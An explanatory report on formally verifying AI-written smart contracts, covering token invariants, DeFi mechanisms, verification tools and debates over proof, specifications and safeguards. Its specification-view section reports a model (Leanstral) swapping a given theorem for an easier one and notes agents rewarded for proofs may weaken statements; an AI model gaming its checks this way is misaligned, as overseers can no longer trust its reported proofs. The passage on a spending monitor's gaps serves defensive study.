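# Formal verification of AI-generated code: smart contracts, their interactions, and autonomous agents

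## Smart contracts, specifications and what a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a model of a program has a stated property in every case the model covers. Engineers have long used it on critical systems such as aircraft controls, and since the mid-2010s they have also used it on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central authority. It can hold, lend or pay out money according to its code alone.

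Language models now write smart contracts. They can also act as AI agents, choosing and carrying out actions through tools over many steps. An agent with a wallet can call contracts and deal with other agents without a person approving each action. A proof can settle a precise question about one contract, whether a person or a model wrote the contract. It is harder to determine how much the proof settles once contracts call one another and agents call the contracts, and that depends on exactly what was proved.

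### How a smart contract works

*Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2026), a set of lecture notes on contracts for the Ethereum blockchain, treats a contract as a state machine. The state consists of the contract's account balance and the data in its permanent storage, and the contract's functions are the transitions. A contract has no main routine. It stays on the chain and runs only when someone calls one of its functions. Execution is deterministic, so the same state and transaction always give the same next state, and the ordered list of past transactions determines the current state.

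Transactions are all-or-nothing. If a programmer writes `require(x < 100)` and the condition is false when execution reaches that line, the call reverts, which undoes every change it had made. The caller loses only the execution fee, known as gas. Other run-time errors also revert the call. A function may call functions of other contracts, which may call further ones, all within the single transaction that a user started.

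A smart contract's code is public, often including the readable source, and attackers study it. The code is also typically immutable. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bug found after deployment stays unless the contract has an upgrade mechanism. Tripakis lists some of the consequences, including the theft of about $50 million from a fund called The DAO in June 2016 and a $200 million hack of the exchange Cetus in May 2025.

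### Market makers, lending markets, price feeds and flash loans

Most of the money in smart contracts is in decentralised finance (DeFi), which includes exchanges, lenders and similar services. An *automated market maker* (AMM) is an exchange where people trade against a reserve of two tokens instead of with a counterparty through an order book. If the reserves are x and y, it accepts any trade that keeps their product, k = x × y, constant. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente, 2026) works through a case with reserves of 40 and 60, so k = 2,400. A trader who pays in 10 of the first token raises that reserve to 50, so the other must fall to 48, and the trader receives 12. With a 0.3% fee, the trader receives about 11.97 and the product rises slightly, which benefits those who supplied the reserves. The price is the ratio of the reserves,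 so each trade changes it. At the margin, one unit of the first token was worth about 1.5 of the second before this trade and 0.96 after it. Uniswap, the best-known exchange of this kind, held about $4 billion in January 2026.

A *lending market* pools deposits and lends them out at interest. Borrowers are pseudonymous, so a lender can hardly sue them. *Formal Analysis of Lending Pools in Decentralized Finance* (2022) explains that lenders rely instead on collateral, which must be worth more than the loan. Suppose a market requires collateral worth at least 120% of the debt. Someone deposits $3,000 of ether (Ethereum's own currency) and borrows $2,000 in a dollar-pegged token, a ratio of 150%. If the ether's value falls to $2,300, the ratio drops to 115%, and anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. This step, called liquidation, protects depositors only if the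 market uses an accurate price for ether.

That knowledge comes from a *price feed*, or oracle, a contract that supplies asset prices to other contracts. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) gives the code for a simple one, in which the owner sets prices and anyone can read them for a small fee. If the feed prices two tokens at 3 and 5, an exchange that uses it pays out 6 units of the second for 10 of the first. A contract can instead take its price from an automated market maker's reserves, which requires no trusted owner but allows a large enough trade to shift the price.

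A *flash loan* is a loan that the borrower takes and repays within one transaction. If a final check finds that the money has not been returned, the whole transaction reverts, which undoes the loan. The lender asks for no collateral because it cannot lose the principal. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), an early study of flash loans, notes that a borrower can take the entire pool at any time. Anyone who can pay the interest and the gas can therefore control a very large sum for the length of one transaction, which is why attackers like flash loans.

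### A token contract and its proof

The contract below issues one token for each unit of ether that a user deposits, and lets holders pass tokens on.

```solidity
contract Token {
    mapping(address => uint) balances;
    uint totalSupply;

    function deposit() public payable {
        balances[msg.sender] += msg.value;
        totalSupply += msg.value;
    }

    function transfer(address to, uint amount) public {
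        require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
        balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
        uint credited = balances[to] + amount;
        balances[to] = credited;
    }
}
```

Here `balances` maps each address to a whole number, initially zero. `msg.sender` is the caller, and `msg.value` is the ether sent with the call.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the program must do. Tripakis writes the claim to prove as P ⊨ φ, meaning that the program P, described mathematically, satisfies the property φ. The specification of a single function usually consists of a *precondition*, which is what the function may assume when it starts, and a *postcondition*, which is what it guarantees when it ends. For `transfer`, the precondition is that the sender holds at least `amount`. The obvious postcondition, that the sender's balance falls by `amount` and the recipient's rises by `amount`,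 fails when someone sends tokens to herself, because her balance should stay the same. A verification tool would report this case as a *counterexample*, a concrete run that violates the property. Here the code is right and the specification needs correcting. Tripakis remarks that people often make mistakes when writing down what they mean by correct.

An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. In *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*, a talk to Ethereum developers, Reitwiessner (2016) asked whether a transfer of a similar token leaves the sum of all balances unchanged. For the contract above, the natural invariant is that the sum of all balances, S, equals `totalSupply`, T.

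- At deployment every balance is zero and so is the supply: S = T = 0.
- A deposit of v raises one balance by v and the supply by v. If S = T before, then S + v = T + v after.
- A transfer of n to someone else lowers one balance by n and raises another by n. S does not change, and the function never touches T.
- A transfer of n to oneself lowers a balance by n and then raises the same balance by n. Again S and T stay as they were.
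- A call that reverts changes nothing.

By induction on the number of calls, S = T in every state the contract can reach, for all users, amounts and orders of events. The argument used ordinary arithmetic, but the machine's integers have a maximum of 2^256 − 1. Current Solidity, the language of the example, reverts when a sum would exceed that limit, so the last case covers it. In early versions, the sum wrapped around to a small number without an error, and a proof for those versions would have to rule out overflow separately.

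Now move one line. Let the function compute `credited` before it debits the sender:

```solidity
        require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
        uint credited = balances[to] + amount;
        balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
        balances[to] = credited;
```

Transfers between two different people work as before. But suppose Ada holds all 10 tokens in existence and sends 10 to herself. The check passes, `credited` becomes 20, the debit takes her balance to 0, and the last line sets it to 20. Now S = 20 while T = 10. Ada has doubled her money and can do so again. The proof fails at the fourth bullet, and a tool attempting it would return this run or a similar one.

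Proving a property often requires proving a stronger one. For example, a correct contract never lets a single balance exceed the total supply, but a step-by-step proof of that claim alone fails. Suppose the supply is 10 and two users hold 10 tokens each. Each balance is within the limit, but if one user sends the other a token, the recipient has 11. The contract can never reach the starting state in this example, but the claim does not rule it out. The stronger property that the balances sum to the total supply (S = T) does rule it out, and it implies the original claim because balances cannot be negative. Tripakis gives three checks for a candidate invariant Φ: every initial state satisfies Φ, every step from a state that satisfies Φ leads to another that does, and Φ implies the desired property.

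In a tutorial, RareSkills, which teaches contract programming, proves the weak claim for a similar token that wraps ether. It tells the prover to skip the transfer functions, on the grounds that they only move tokens already in the supply. It also warns that such filters can hide real bugs, and this filter would hide Ada's trick.

### What the proof rests on

Even the full invariant leaves much unproved. It concerns only totals, so it still holds if someone steals funds from another account. In the shortened code on Reitwiessner's slide, the caller chooses which account to transfer from, and the code never checks that the account belongs to the caller. Anyone could therefore empty someone else's account without changing the total. *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the documentation for Solidity's own checker, makes the more general point that verification compares the implementation with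 the specification, and someone must still decide whether the specification is the right one.

A proof also applies only to a *model*, a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings that always leaves something out. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) represents token balances as real numbers, whereas actual contracts use whole units and round. This makes the economics easier to follow, but a theorem proved in the model cannot rule out losses from rounding. The paper also represents the price feed as a function that assigns each token a positive price, but does not model whether those prices are accurate.

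A verification tool is *sound* if it never accepts a program that lacks the property. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to be reliable: the checker, the description of the programming language, and, if the proof concerns source code, the compiler that turns it into the bytecode the blockchain executes. Because compilers sometimes introduce errors, a team at the software company ConsenSys began writing a formal description of Ethereum's virtual machine in 2022 to prove properties of the bytecode directly, according to Dafny (2025), the project behind the verification language the team used. This approach removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds the description, which covers some 150 machine instructions and must match the real machine.

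### Proof beside testing and auditing

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. A single amount in the token contract can take about 10^77 values, so no test suite can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. As Edsger Dijkstra observed, tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. How much this matters depends on the bug. One test is enough to find Ada's trick if the tester thinks of self-transfers, but a tester who draws sender and recipient at random from all possible addresses will almost certainly miss it.

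In an audit, outside experts, usually from another company, read the code before deployment, often with the help of testing and analysis tools, and write a report. Auditors can notice that a specification is missing or silly, which a prover cannot detect. They can also overlook things, and their report is not a guarantee.

Proof gives the guarantee but takes a lot of work. In Tripakis's course, a 12-line sorting program needed 10 to 18 lines of specification and about 600 lines of proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software in which a small kernel checks every step). A specification for sorting is also easy to get wrong. If it requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The Ethereum project's guide, *Formal verification of smart contracts*, acknowledges that proof takes more skill and money than testing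 or auditing, but argues that the cost of errors in contracts justifies it. This seems right for small contracts that hold large sums, though the case is weaker if the specification is as hard to get right as the code.

### Why no tool can decide everything

There is also a limit in principle, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has it.

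No tool can always tell whether a program ever empties a certain account. Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages* contains a proof of this kind. Suppose such a tool existed. For any program D that does not touch the account, we could write a new program that runs D and then empties the account. The new program empties the account if and only if D finishes, so the tool could decide whether arbitrary programs finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

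This does not strictly apply to Ethereum contracts. Every step costs gas, so every run ends, and storage is finite, so a tool could in theory enumerate all the states. In practice this helps little, because the number of states grows too quickly. When Tripakis enlarged a toy model from two servers and two clients to six of each, the number of reachable states grew about 13,000-fold, to 117,649. A single 256-bit variable in a contract has far more possible values than that.

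Some tools work around the problem by setting a *bound*. They examine every run of up to, say, ten steps, and miss a bug that needs eleven. Others *approximate*, so they sometimes return "unknown" or raise false alarms. Tripakis quotes smart-contract researchers who argue that a tool can be wrong in 95% of its warnings and still be useful, provided it warns rarely and the remaining 5% are exploitable. A language without unrestricted loops or recursion can avoid the theorem, but some programs cannot be written in it.

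The last way out is *human help*. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) concludes from Rice's theorem that users will sometimes have to help complete the proof, for instance by supplying an invariant, as well as write the specification. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, distinguishes finding true assertions about a program (analysis) from checking proposed ones (verification). It proves a version of Rice's theorem for both, so neither can be fully automated, but analysis is harder. In the token example, the hard part was thinking of S = T, while checking the five cases was routine. It doesn't matter who proposes the invariant, because a sound checker rejects a bad one.

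## Three views of what proof can do for AI-written code

A language model can write both a program and its proof, because a sound checker will reject a bad proof. People who work on verification and contract security disagree about how much this will achieve. Some want machine-written code to ship with machine-checked proofs, at least where a failure would be serious (the *proof view*). Others think that proofs are becoming easy to produce and that the hard part is now choosing what to prove, and about which model of the program (the *specification view*). A third group expects losses to come from things a contract's proof does not cover, so they want monitoring, spending limits and well-designed incentives alongside proof or in place of it (the *safeguards view*). The views differ in emphasis, and most of the people below hold parts of more than one.

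### The proof view

AI now produces code faster than people can read it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Google and Microsoft both put the AI-generated share of their new code at 25–30%, and that Anthropic's agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. That is about 7,000 lines a day, far more than a person could carefully review. De Moura wrote, "No one is formally verifying the result." In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) had already argued that proof would let people skip reviewing AI-generated code, just as they now skip reading the machine code that a compiler produces.

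AI also helps attackers. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, a formal methods company, finds this alarming because an attacker with similar models needs only one bug, while the defender has to find them all. Even strong models can miss bugs. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers verifying parts of the Monad blockchain describe bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked and their proof work exposed.

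Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a Lean proof, because Lean's kernel checks it. Lean is a large piece of software, but de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (interview with Ben Lorica, 2026) that only the kernel has to be right for a proof to count. Users can also export a proof and run it through a different checker, and two of these checkers have correctness proofs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system on this principle and used it to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, other agents searched for proofs on their own, and a proof counted only if the kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications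 and machine description. A sceptic has to read only the 26,000 lines, which would take a long time but is feasible.

Proof used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, argues that language models have removed this obstacle, and reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

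Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applies the argument to blockchains. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) starts from the danger that bugs pose in immutable contracts, which grows as AI gets better at finding them. Buterin thinks that this danger is temporary and that defenders will end up better placed than before. In his announcement of the essay, reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he calls this "a much more optimistic take". Others conclude that defenders must now outspend attackers on AI, or that developers should stop publishing their source code.

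Buterin recommends proof where the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. One of his examples is a STARK, a cryptographic certificate that a computation gave a certain result, which others can check without repeating the computation. The software is very complex, but its main security property fits in one line. If there is a certificate that program P gives y on input x, then either P(x) = y or someone has broken the underlying hash function. When no such short statement exists, Buterin suggests writing the program twice, once for speed and once for readability, and proving that the two versions always behave the same way. AI can then write low-level code that hardly anyone could follow, while people read the other version. A project called evm-asm is attempting this for Ethereum's virtual machine.

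Buterin is less absolute than Galois about patching. He quotes Mozilla's developers, who believe that defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all, and he points out that their post never mentions formal verification. He thinks proof speeds up a decline in vulnerabilities that had already begun with safer languages, sandboxing and better testing. Mozilla's hope seems reasonable for a browser, which can be fixed overnight, but Galois' argument is stronger for a contract that nobody can change, because its bugs must be removed before deployment.

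Holders of this view also expect proof to help where components meet. De Moura writes, in a passage quoted in a thread on the programming forum Lobsters, that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". One reader there called this a mistake. Buterin observes that the worst bugs often occur where two subsystems that people have examined separately interact, and that a machine can check an argument about the whole system that no person could hold in mind. His claim requires someone to prove a theorem about the whole system, while de Moura's would let people combine separate proofs. That works only if the shared specification records everything each component assumes about the others.

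### The specification view

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that he had asked a model to formalise one of the company's codebases, and that a couple of short prompts had produced 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification, a company that verifies smart contracts, accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news. They say that AI has made verification feasible for targets where it was not a few years ago. But they argue that a run like Cherny's cannot show that the code is correct. A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. If one language model wrote the description of the program, the property to be proved and the proof, and nobody reviewed the description or the property, the theorem may have little to do with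 the software.

One risk is that the formal model doesn't match the program. A language model that translates source code into Lean may leave out an error path, or assume that a function never receives a second call before it has finished the first, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus would rather have a conventional program translate the code using fixed rules. Such a translator can also contain mistakes, but correcting a rule corrects every translation that used it, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be found case by case. A simpler check is to run the Lean model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some translation errors but doesn't prove that there are none.

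The other risk is proving the wrong property. As Tolmach and Klaus put it, "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result". Before anyone can verify a queue that several processes share, they have to make choices that the prover cannot make. They have to decide whether the aim is to keep items in order, to prevent memory errors or to ensure that no process blocks the others, which operations count as indivisible, and whether the machine can run out of memory.

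Research on AI-written verified code usually reports the percentage of programs that the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Aditya Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue that it should also report whether the proof refers to the intended specification at all, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted.

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification defines "largest" exactly but the function's postcondition never mentions that definition, the verifier accepts the function without checking that it returns the largest number. If the postcondition does use a definition named `MaxCorrect`, but that definition only requires the result to be at least zero, a function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Turning the postcondition into a runnable test and giving it answers known to be wrong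 can catch this. If it accepts 0 for that list, it is too weak.

A short automatic scan catches the missing reference, but it also rejects some sound postconditions that state their property directly. In one pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt, the verifier accepted roughly forty times as many programs as passed this scan. They object that readers cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the rest were correct, but they do not conclude that the rest were wrong.

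Better provers do not resolve this objection and could make the problem worse. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Buterin saw something similar when Leanstral, a model trained to write Lean, replaced the statement he had given it with an easier one. Comparing the final theorem with the approved one catches such a substitution, but does not help if the approved theorem was too weak from the start.

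### The safeguards view

In November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error to steal more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer. Trail of Bits, a security company that had reviewed parts of Balancer's code in 2021, then published *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. In 2021, the industry's largest thefts came from stolen keys, compromised websites and faulty access controls, and few people considered rounding a serious danger. A specification written that year would probably have reflected the same priorities. Because attackers keep learning while the contract stays the same, a list of properties that looked complete at deployment can turn out to have a gap years later.

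The company still recommends, first, that developers write better specifications. They should document and justify every rounding invariant, because the usual rule, that rounding must favour the protocol, can miss losses that arise over several operations. They should then test those invariants by *fuzzing*, running the code on large numbers of generated inputs, and update the tests after every new kind of attack. But Trail of Bits also holds that developers have to accept some risk even in high-assurance software, and that they should not do so without further controls to limit the damage. A rate limit caps how much money can leave in a given period, a time lock delays a sensitive change so that others have time to react, and a pause guardian can halt the contract.

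These controls work even when nobody foresaw the attack. A rate limit caps withdrawals whether the cause is a rounding error or a stolen key. But a limit that stops a thief may also stop a large customer, and a pause guardian is a trusted party, which many contracts exist to avoid. A flash-loan attack finishes within one transaction, so an alert can protect only the money that remains.

Much of the money is also lost for reasons unrelated to contract code. If someone steals the owner's key and withdraws the funds, the contract may be doing what its specification requires. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* notes that most exploits begin off the blockchain. It assumes that code failures caused 15–20% of the roughly $3.5 billion lost in 2025, or $525–700 million.

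Other risks depend on how people respond to incentives. A lending market's code can let people liquidate loans by buying the collateral at a discount, but it cannot make them do so. If prices fall fast enough, the discount may no longer attract anyone, even if the code has been proved to compute it correctly.

The argument goes further for AI agents, because nobody has a short, exact description of how a language model will behave. A runtime monitor, which checks each action as it happens and blocks those that break a rule, does not need one. It can refuse any payment above $1,000, whatever the agent's reasoning. But it enforces only the rules it has, so a hundred payments of $900 would pass unless another rule covered the total.

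### What the holders concede

Buterin accepts most of the specification view. He writes that "provable correctness" never establishes correctness in the ordinary sense, because that would mean comparing the program with what people intended, and nobody can write an intention down in full. In the failures of verified software he reviews, the developers had either proved only part of the system or forgotten to state an important property. He admits that ten versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw. His remedy is to express the intention in several independent ways, such as tests, types, a readable version of the program and properties that different people propose, and to check by machine that they agree. This makes a shared misunderstanding less likely, but still possible.

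He also accepts part of the safeguards view. He expects software to divide into a small secure core that is worth proving correct and a much larger outer part that will remain buggy and should run in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible. Proof and safeguards work well together here because a spending limit is a short property. Proving that a contract never pays out more than a fixed amount per day is far easier than proving that every payment is wise.

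Yoichi Hirai, whose work on evm-asm Buterin praises, is among the most enthusiastic about proof. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes approving AI-written changes on his phone from a café, because a pass from the automatic checks "usually means correct". But in a talk to Ethereum developers, *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026), he asked how anyone knows that what a theorem prover proves corresponds to reality. He recommended programming languages that a few pages can describe, so that people can compare the formal definitions with what they know.

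Those who put less weight on proof also concede that it has uses. Trail of Bits includes formal verification in its guidance, although it considers fuzzing the most effective way to test invariants. Nethermind argues that proof is becoming worthwhile for the few components whose failure would be catastrophic, even if most thefts start elsewhere. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker ridicules the idea of formally verifying that synthetic DNA is safe for humans, which the speaker thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software. Alperen Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that AI has made formal verification mainstream and that he is very optimistic about it. But hearing that someone has formally verified a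 system does not make him much more confident, because people mean so many different things by the phrase.

Commercial interest may explain some of the difference in emphasis. Galois and Runtime Verification sell formal methods, while Trail of Bits sells security reviews and maintains two fuzzers. Their arguments still deserve consideration, because they depend on questions that evidence can help answer.

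### The questions that divide them

1. What do verification tools prove about a single contract? The proof view depends on guarantees that cover every input and every sequence of calls. A tool that examines only short runs, or often answers "unknown", offers less.
2. Can language models write the proofs? If they succeed only on small or familiar programs, proof remains expensive and most AI-written code will ship without it.
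3. Does the proof concern the right program and the right property? The specification view predicts that errors will collect here as proofs get cheaper. The proof view needs people, or independent checks, to catch them.
4. Do proofs about separate contracts still hold when the contracts call one another? De Moura expects a shared specification to ensure this. The safeguards view expects attackers to keep finding assumptions that nobody wrote down.
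5. Can anyone model an AI agent well enough to prove something useful about it? If not, proof may still apply to the contracts that an agent calls and to the limits on its wallet, but its choices within those limits will need some other form of control.

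## How verification tools check a single contract

Verification tools usually return a one-word answer such as "verified" or "safe". How much that answer covers depends on how the tool works. The token contract from the start of the report is a simple test case. Its `deposit` function increases the caller's balance and the total supply by the amount of ether sent. The rule to check is that *a deposit raises the depositor's balance by exactly the amount sent*.

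Most of the tools turn such a rule into a search for a run that breaks it. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) uses C(σ, σ′) to describe the steps the code can take from state σ to state σ′, and Φ(σ, σ′) for the property. The tool uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and bit strings can be satisfied, to look for values that make C true and Φ false. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver shows that there are none, the property holds in the tool's model of the contract.

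### Symbolic execution

Halmos, hevm and Kontrol run a contract's bytecode on unknown values instead of concrete inputs. When execution reaches a branch that depends on an unknown value, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. The conditions along a path form its *path condition*. In a compiled contract, the first such branch comes before any function starts, because the bytecode compares the first four bytes of the call with an identifier for each function. *Detecting Token Systems on Ethereum* (2018) shows this step for a standard token. In its example, the engine follows one path where the four bytes match the identifier for `transfer`, then goes back and follows another where they don't.

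Write b for the depositor's balance before the call, b′ for the balance after it, t for the total supply before and v for the amount sent. Each of the two additions in `deposit` reverts on overflow, which gives three paths:

- b + v is 2^256 or more, and the call reverts.
- b + v fits but t + v does not, and the call reverts.
- Both sums fit, and the call ends with b′ = b + v.

The rule concerns successful deposits, so only the last path matters. The tool gives the solver that path's condition together with b′ = b + v and the negated rule, b′ ≠ b + v. The last two contradict each other, so no counterexample exists and the rule passes. Suppose a language model had written `=` instead of `+=` in the first line. The call would end with b′ = v, and the solver would look for values for which v ≠ b + v. One solution is b = 1 and v = 5, where a user who already has 1 unit deposits 5 and ends up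 with 5 instead of 6.

The symbol b is a simplification. The machine's storage is a flat list of numbered slots, and here `balances` has slot 0 and `totalSupply` has slot 1. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) explains that a user's balance is stored in the slot whose number is a hash of the user's address and 0. If that hash were 1 for some user, the balance and the total supply would share a slot, `deposit` would add v to it twice, and the rule would be false. Nobody expects to find such an address, but a solver given no facts about the hash function would return it as a counterexample.

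The tools therefore make assumptions about hashing. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) compares them. Both hevm and the Certora Prover assume that different inputs never give the same hash, while Halmos replaces the hash with an unspecified function when the input is unknown. The assumption of no collisions is strictly false, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. It does little harm in practice, but proofs that use it are conditional on it.

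`deposit` has no loops and the rule concerns a single call, but other properties depend on earlier transactions. *Manticore* (2019) describes a tool that runs one transaction with unknown value and data, then another from every state the first could produce, and so on. The number of paths grows with each round, so the user has to limit the number of transactions. Loops can also multiply the paths within a single call. The engine in *The Art of The Scam* (2019) abandons a loop after a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears only after more iterations.

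The solver can also run out of time. The tool in *Exploiting The Laws of Order in Smart Contracts* (2018) then treats the path as possible, which may cause a false alarm but does not hide a bug. Other tools skip the path, which can hide a bug. A pass from symbolic execution covers every input, but only for runs within the limits on loops and transactions, and only if the solver answered every query.

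### The Certora Prover

Each `if` can double the number of paths. The Certora Prover, which auditors use widely, avoids handling them one at a time by compiling the contract and the rule into a single formula. Certora (2022) describes the process in a white paper, and *Formally Verifying a Real World Smart Contract* (2023) gives a user's account of it:

1. The ordinary compiler turns the Solidity source into bytecode. The prover starts from this bytecode, so it does not rely on the compiler being right.
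2. A decompiler translates the bytecode into simpler intermediate code, in which each step applies one operation to named values.
3. A static analysis works out facts the solver would struggle to discover, such as which memory writes cannot overlap, and removes variables that do not affect the property.
4. The prover combines the simplified code with the rule into a formula that is true exactly when the rule fails.
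5. Several solvers search for values that satisfy the formula.
6. If one succeeds, the prover translates the values back into a contract state and a call.

Users write rules in Certora's own language. With a function `balanceOf` that returns a balance, the deposit rule looks like this:

```
rule depositRaisesBalance(env e) {
    mathint before = balanceOf(e.msg.sender);
    deposit(e);
    assert balanceOf(e.msg.sender) == before + e.msg.value;
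}
```

In the rule, `e` stands for an arbitrary caller and transaction, and `mathint` is an integer type with no maximum, so the sum cannot overflow. The resulting formula contains the same contradiction as before, b′ = b + v and b′ ≠ b + v, so the solvers report that no values satisfy it.

The rule ignores calls that revert, so a `deposit` function that always reverted would also pass. RareSkills' tutorial on a token that wraps ether adds a separate rule to check that a deposit reverts if and only if the caller has too little ether or the total supply would exceed the maximum.

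By default the prover checks every possible starting state, including ones the contract can never reach. The tutorial's deposit rule also requires the depositor's ether to fall by the amount sent, and RareSkills had to add two assumptions to prove it. The first is that the caller is not the contract itself, because ether sent to oneself doesn't change one's balance. The contract has no code that would make such a call, but the prover includes the case anyway. The second is that the depositor's token balance plus the deposit does not overflow. Without this assumption, the prover could start from a state where one user holds almost 2^256 tokens. RareSkills later replaces it with a proved invariant that no balance exceeds the supply, although the proof leaves out the transfer functions.

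Because the starting states include impossible ones, a pass is a strong result, but a failure may come from a state the contract can never reach. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026) point out in *Neuroforger* that checking whether a counterexample can really happen often takes slow manual analysis. Many counterexamples are real, though. For example, Certora reports finding a contract bug in which a self-transfer creates tokens out of nothing, as in Ada's trick from the start of this report.

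### SolCMC

SolCMC is a checker built into the Solidity compiler. Users state properties as assertions in the contract's own language. Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools*, express a deposit rule by adding a function to the contract. For the token it would be:

```solidity
function checkDeposit() public payable {
    uint before = balances[msg.sender];
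    deposit();
    assert(balances[msg.sender] == before + msg.value);
}
```

SolCMC translates the contract into *constrained Horn clauses*, which are if-then statements about an unknown set of states. Let R be a set that is meant to contain every state the contract can reach. The clauses amount to this:

- The initial state, with all balances and the supply at zero, is in R.
- If a state is in R and a successful call leads from it to another state, that state is in R too.
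- No run of `checkDeposit` from a state in R violates the assertion.

A solver then looks for a definition of R that makes all the clauses true. Any such definition is an invariant strong enough to prove the property. For the deposit rule, R can be the set of all states. To prove that no balance exceeds the supply, the solver has to find a stronger invariant, such as that the balances sum to the supply. In principle SolCMC can find that invariant without help, while a Certora user would have to provide it.

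In practice the search often fails, and tools are known to have trouble with sums over all users. Bartoletti and colleagues found that neither SolCMC nor Certora was likely to prove that the sum of a mapping's values stays the same, a property that a person could check for the token in five short cases. Certora users can work around this by keeping a second copy of the balances in the specification and reasoning about that copy.

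SolCMC reports one of three results. "Safe" means the solver found a suitable R. According to the Solidity documentation, a warning that a failure "happens here" means the checker derived a violation, though the violation may not be real because the checker's model simplifies some things. "Might happen here" means the solver ran out of time. The checker also looks for some errors by default, including division by zero and out-of-bounds array accesses.

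### Proofs over the full machine

SolCMC reads source code, so its results hold for the deployed contract only if the compiler translates that code correctly. Baek cites the July 2023 attack on several pools on the exchange Curve. Their source code, written in the language Vyper, put one shared lock on every function that moved liquidity, so that nobody could enter one while another was running. Some versions of the Vyper compiler instead gave each function its own lock, an error that a proof about the source code would not have detected. Attackers entered a second function while the first was still running and took tens of millions of dollars.

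Tools that start from the bytecode avoid this problem but depend on their description of the Ethereum machine. KEVM is a complete description of that machine in K, a framework for defining programming languages, and its developers test it against Ethereum's official test suite. The symbolic execution tool Kontrol runs on KEVM. Its users write properties as tests in Foundry, a common toolkit, and Kontrol runs them on unknown inputs. Verifiers have also used KEVM to calculate the exact gas that each method of the exchange Uniswap V2 needs. Automatic tools usually don't account for gas.

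Proof assistants go further because their proofs need not depend on an SMT solver. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built EquiVM, a Lean framework that relates bytecode to a readable specification through *refinement*. This means that for every call from every starting state, the bytecode either runs out of gas, reverts as the specification does, or succeeds with the same final accounts and returned data as some successful run of the specification.

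Checking the deposit rule this way means proving that the bytecode refines its specification, then proving that the specification satisfies the rule, which is much easier than reasoning about the bytecode directly. The rule then holds for the bytecode too. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou did this for the harder property, that a token's balances always sum to its supply, assuming only that different variables occupy different storage slots. They report refinement proofs for 35 production contracts, some close to the maximum size Ethereum allows. The proofs leave out gas and events. Some computations were too large for Lean's kernel, so the proofs also depend on Lean's compiler being correct.

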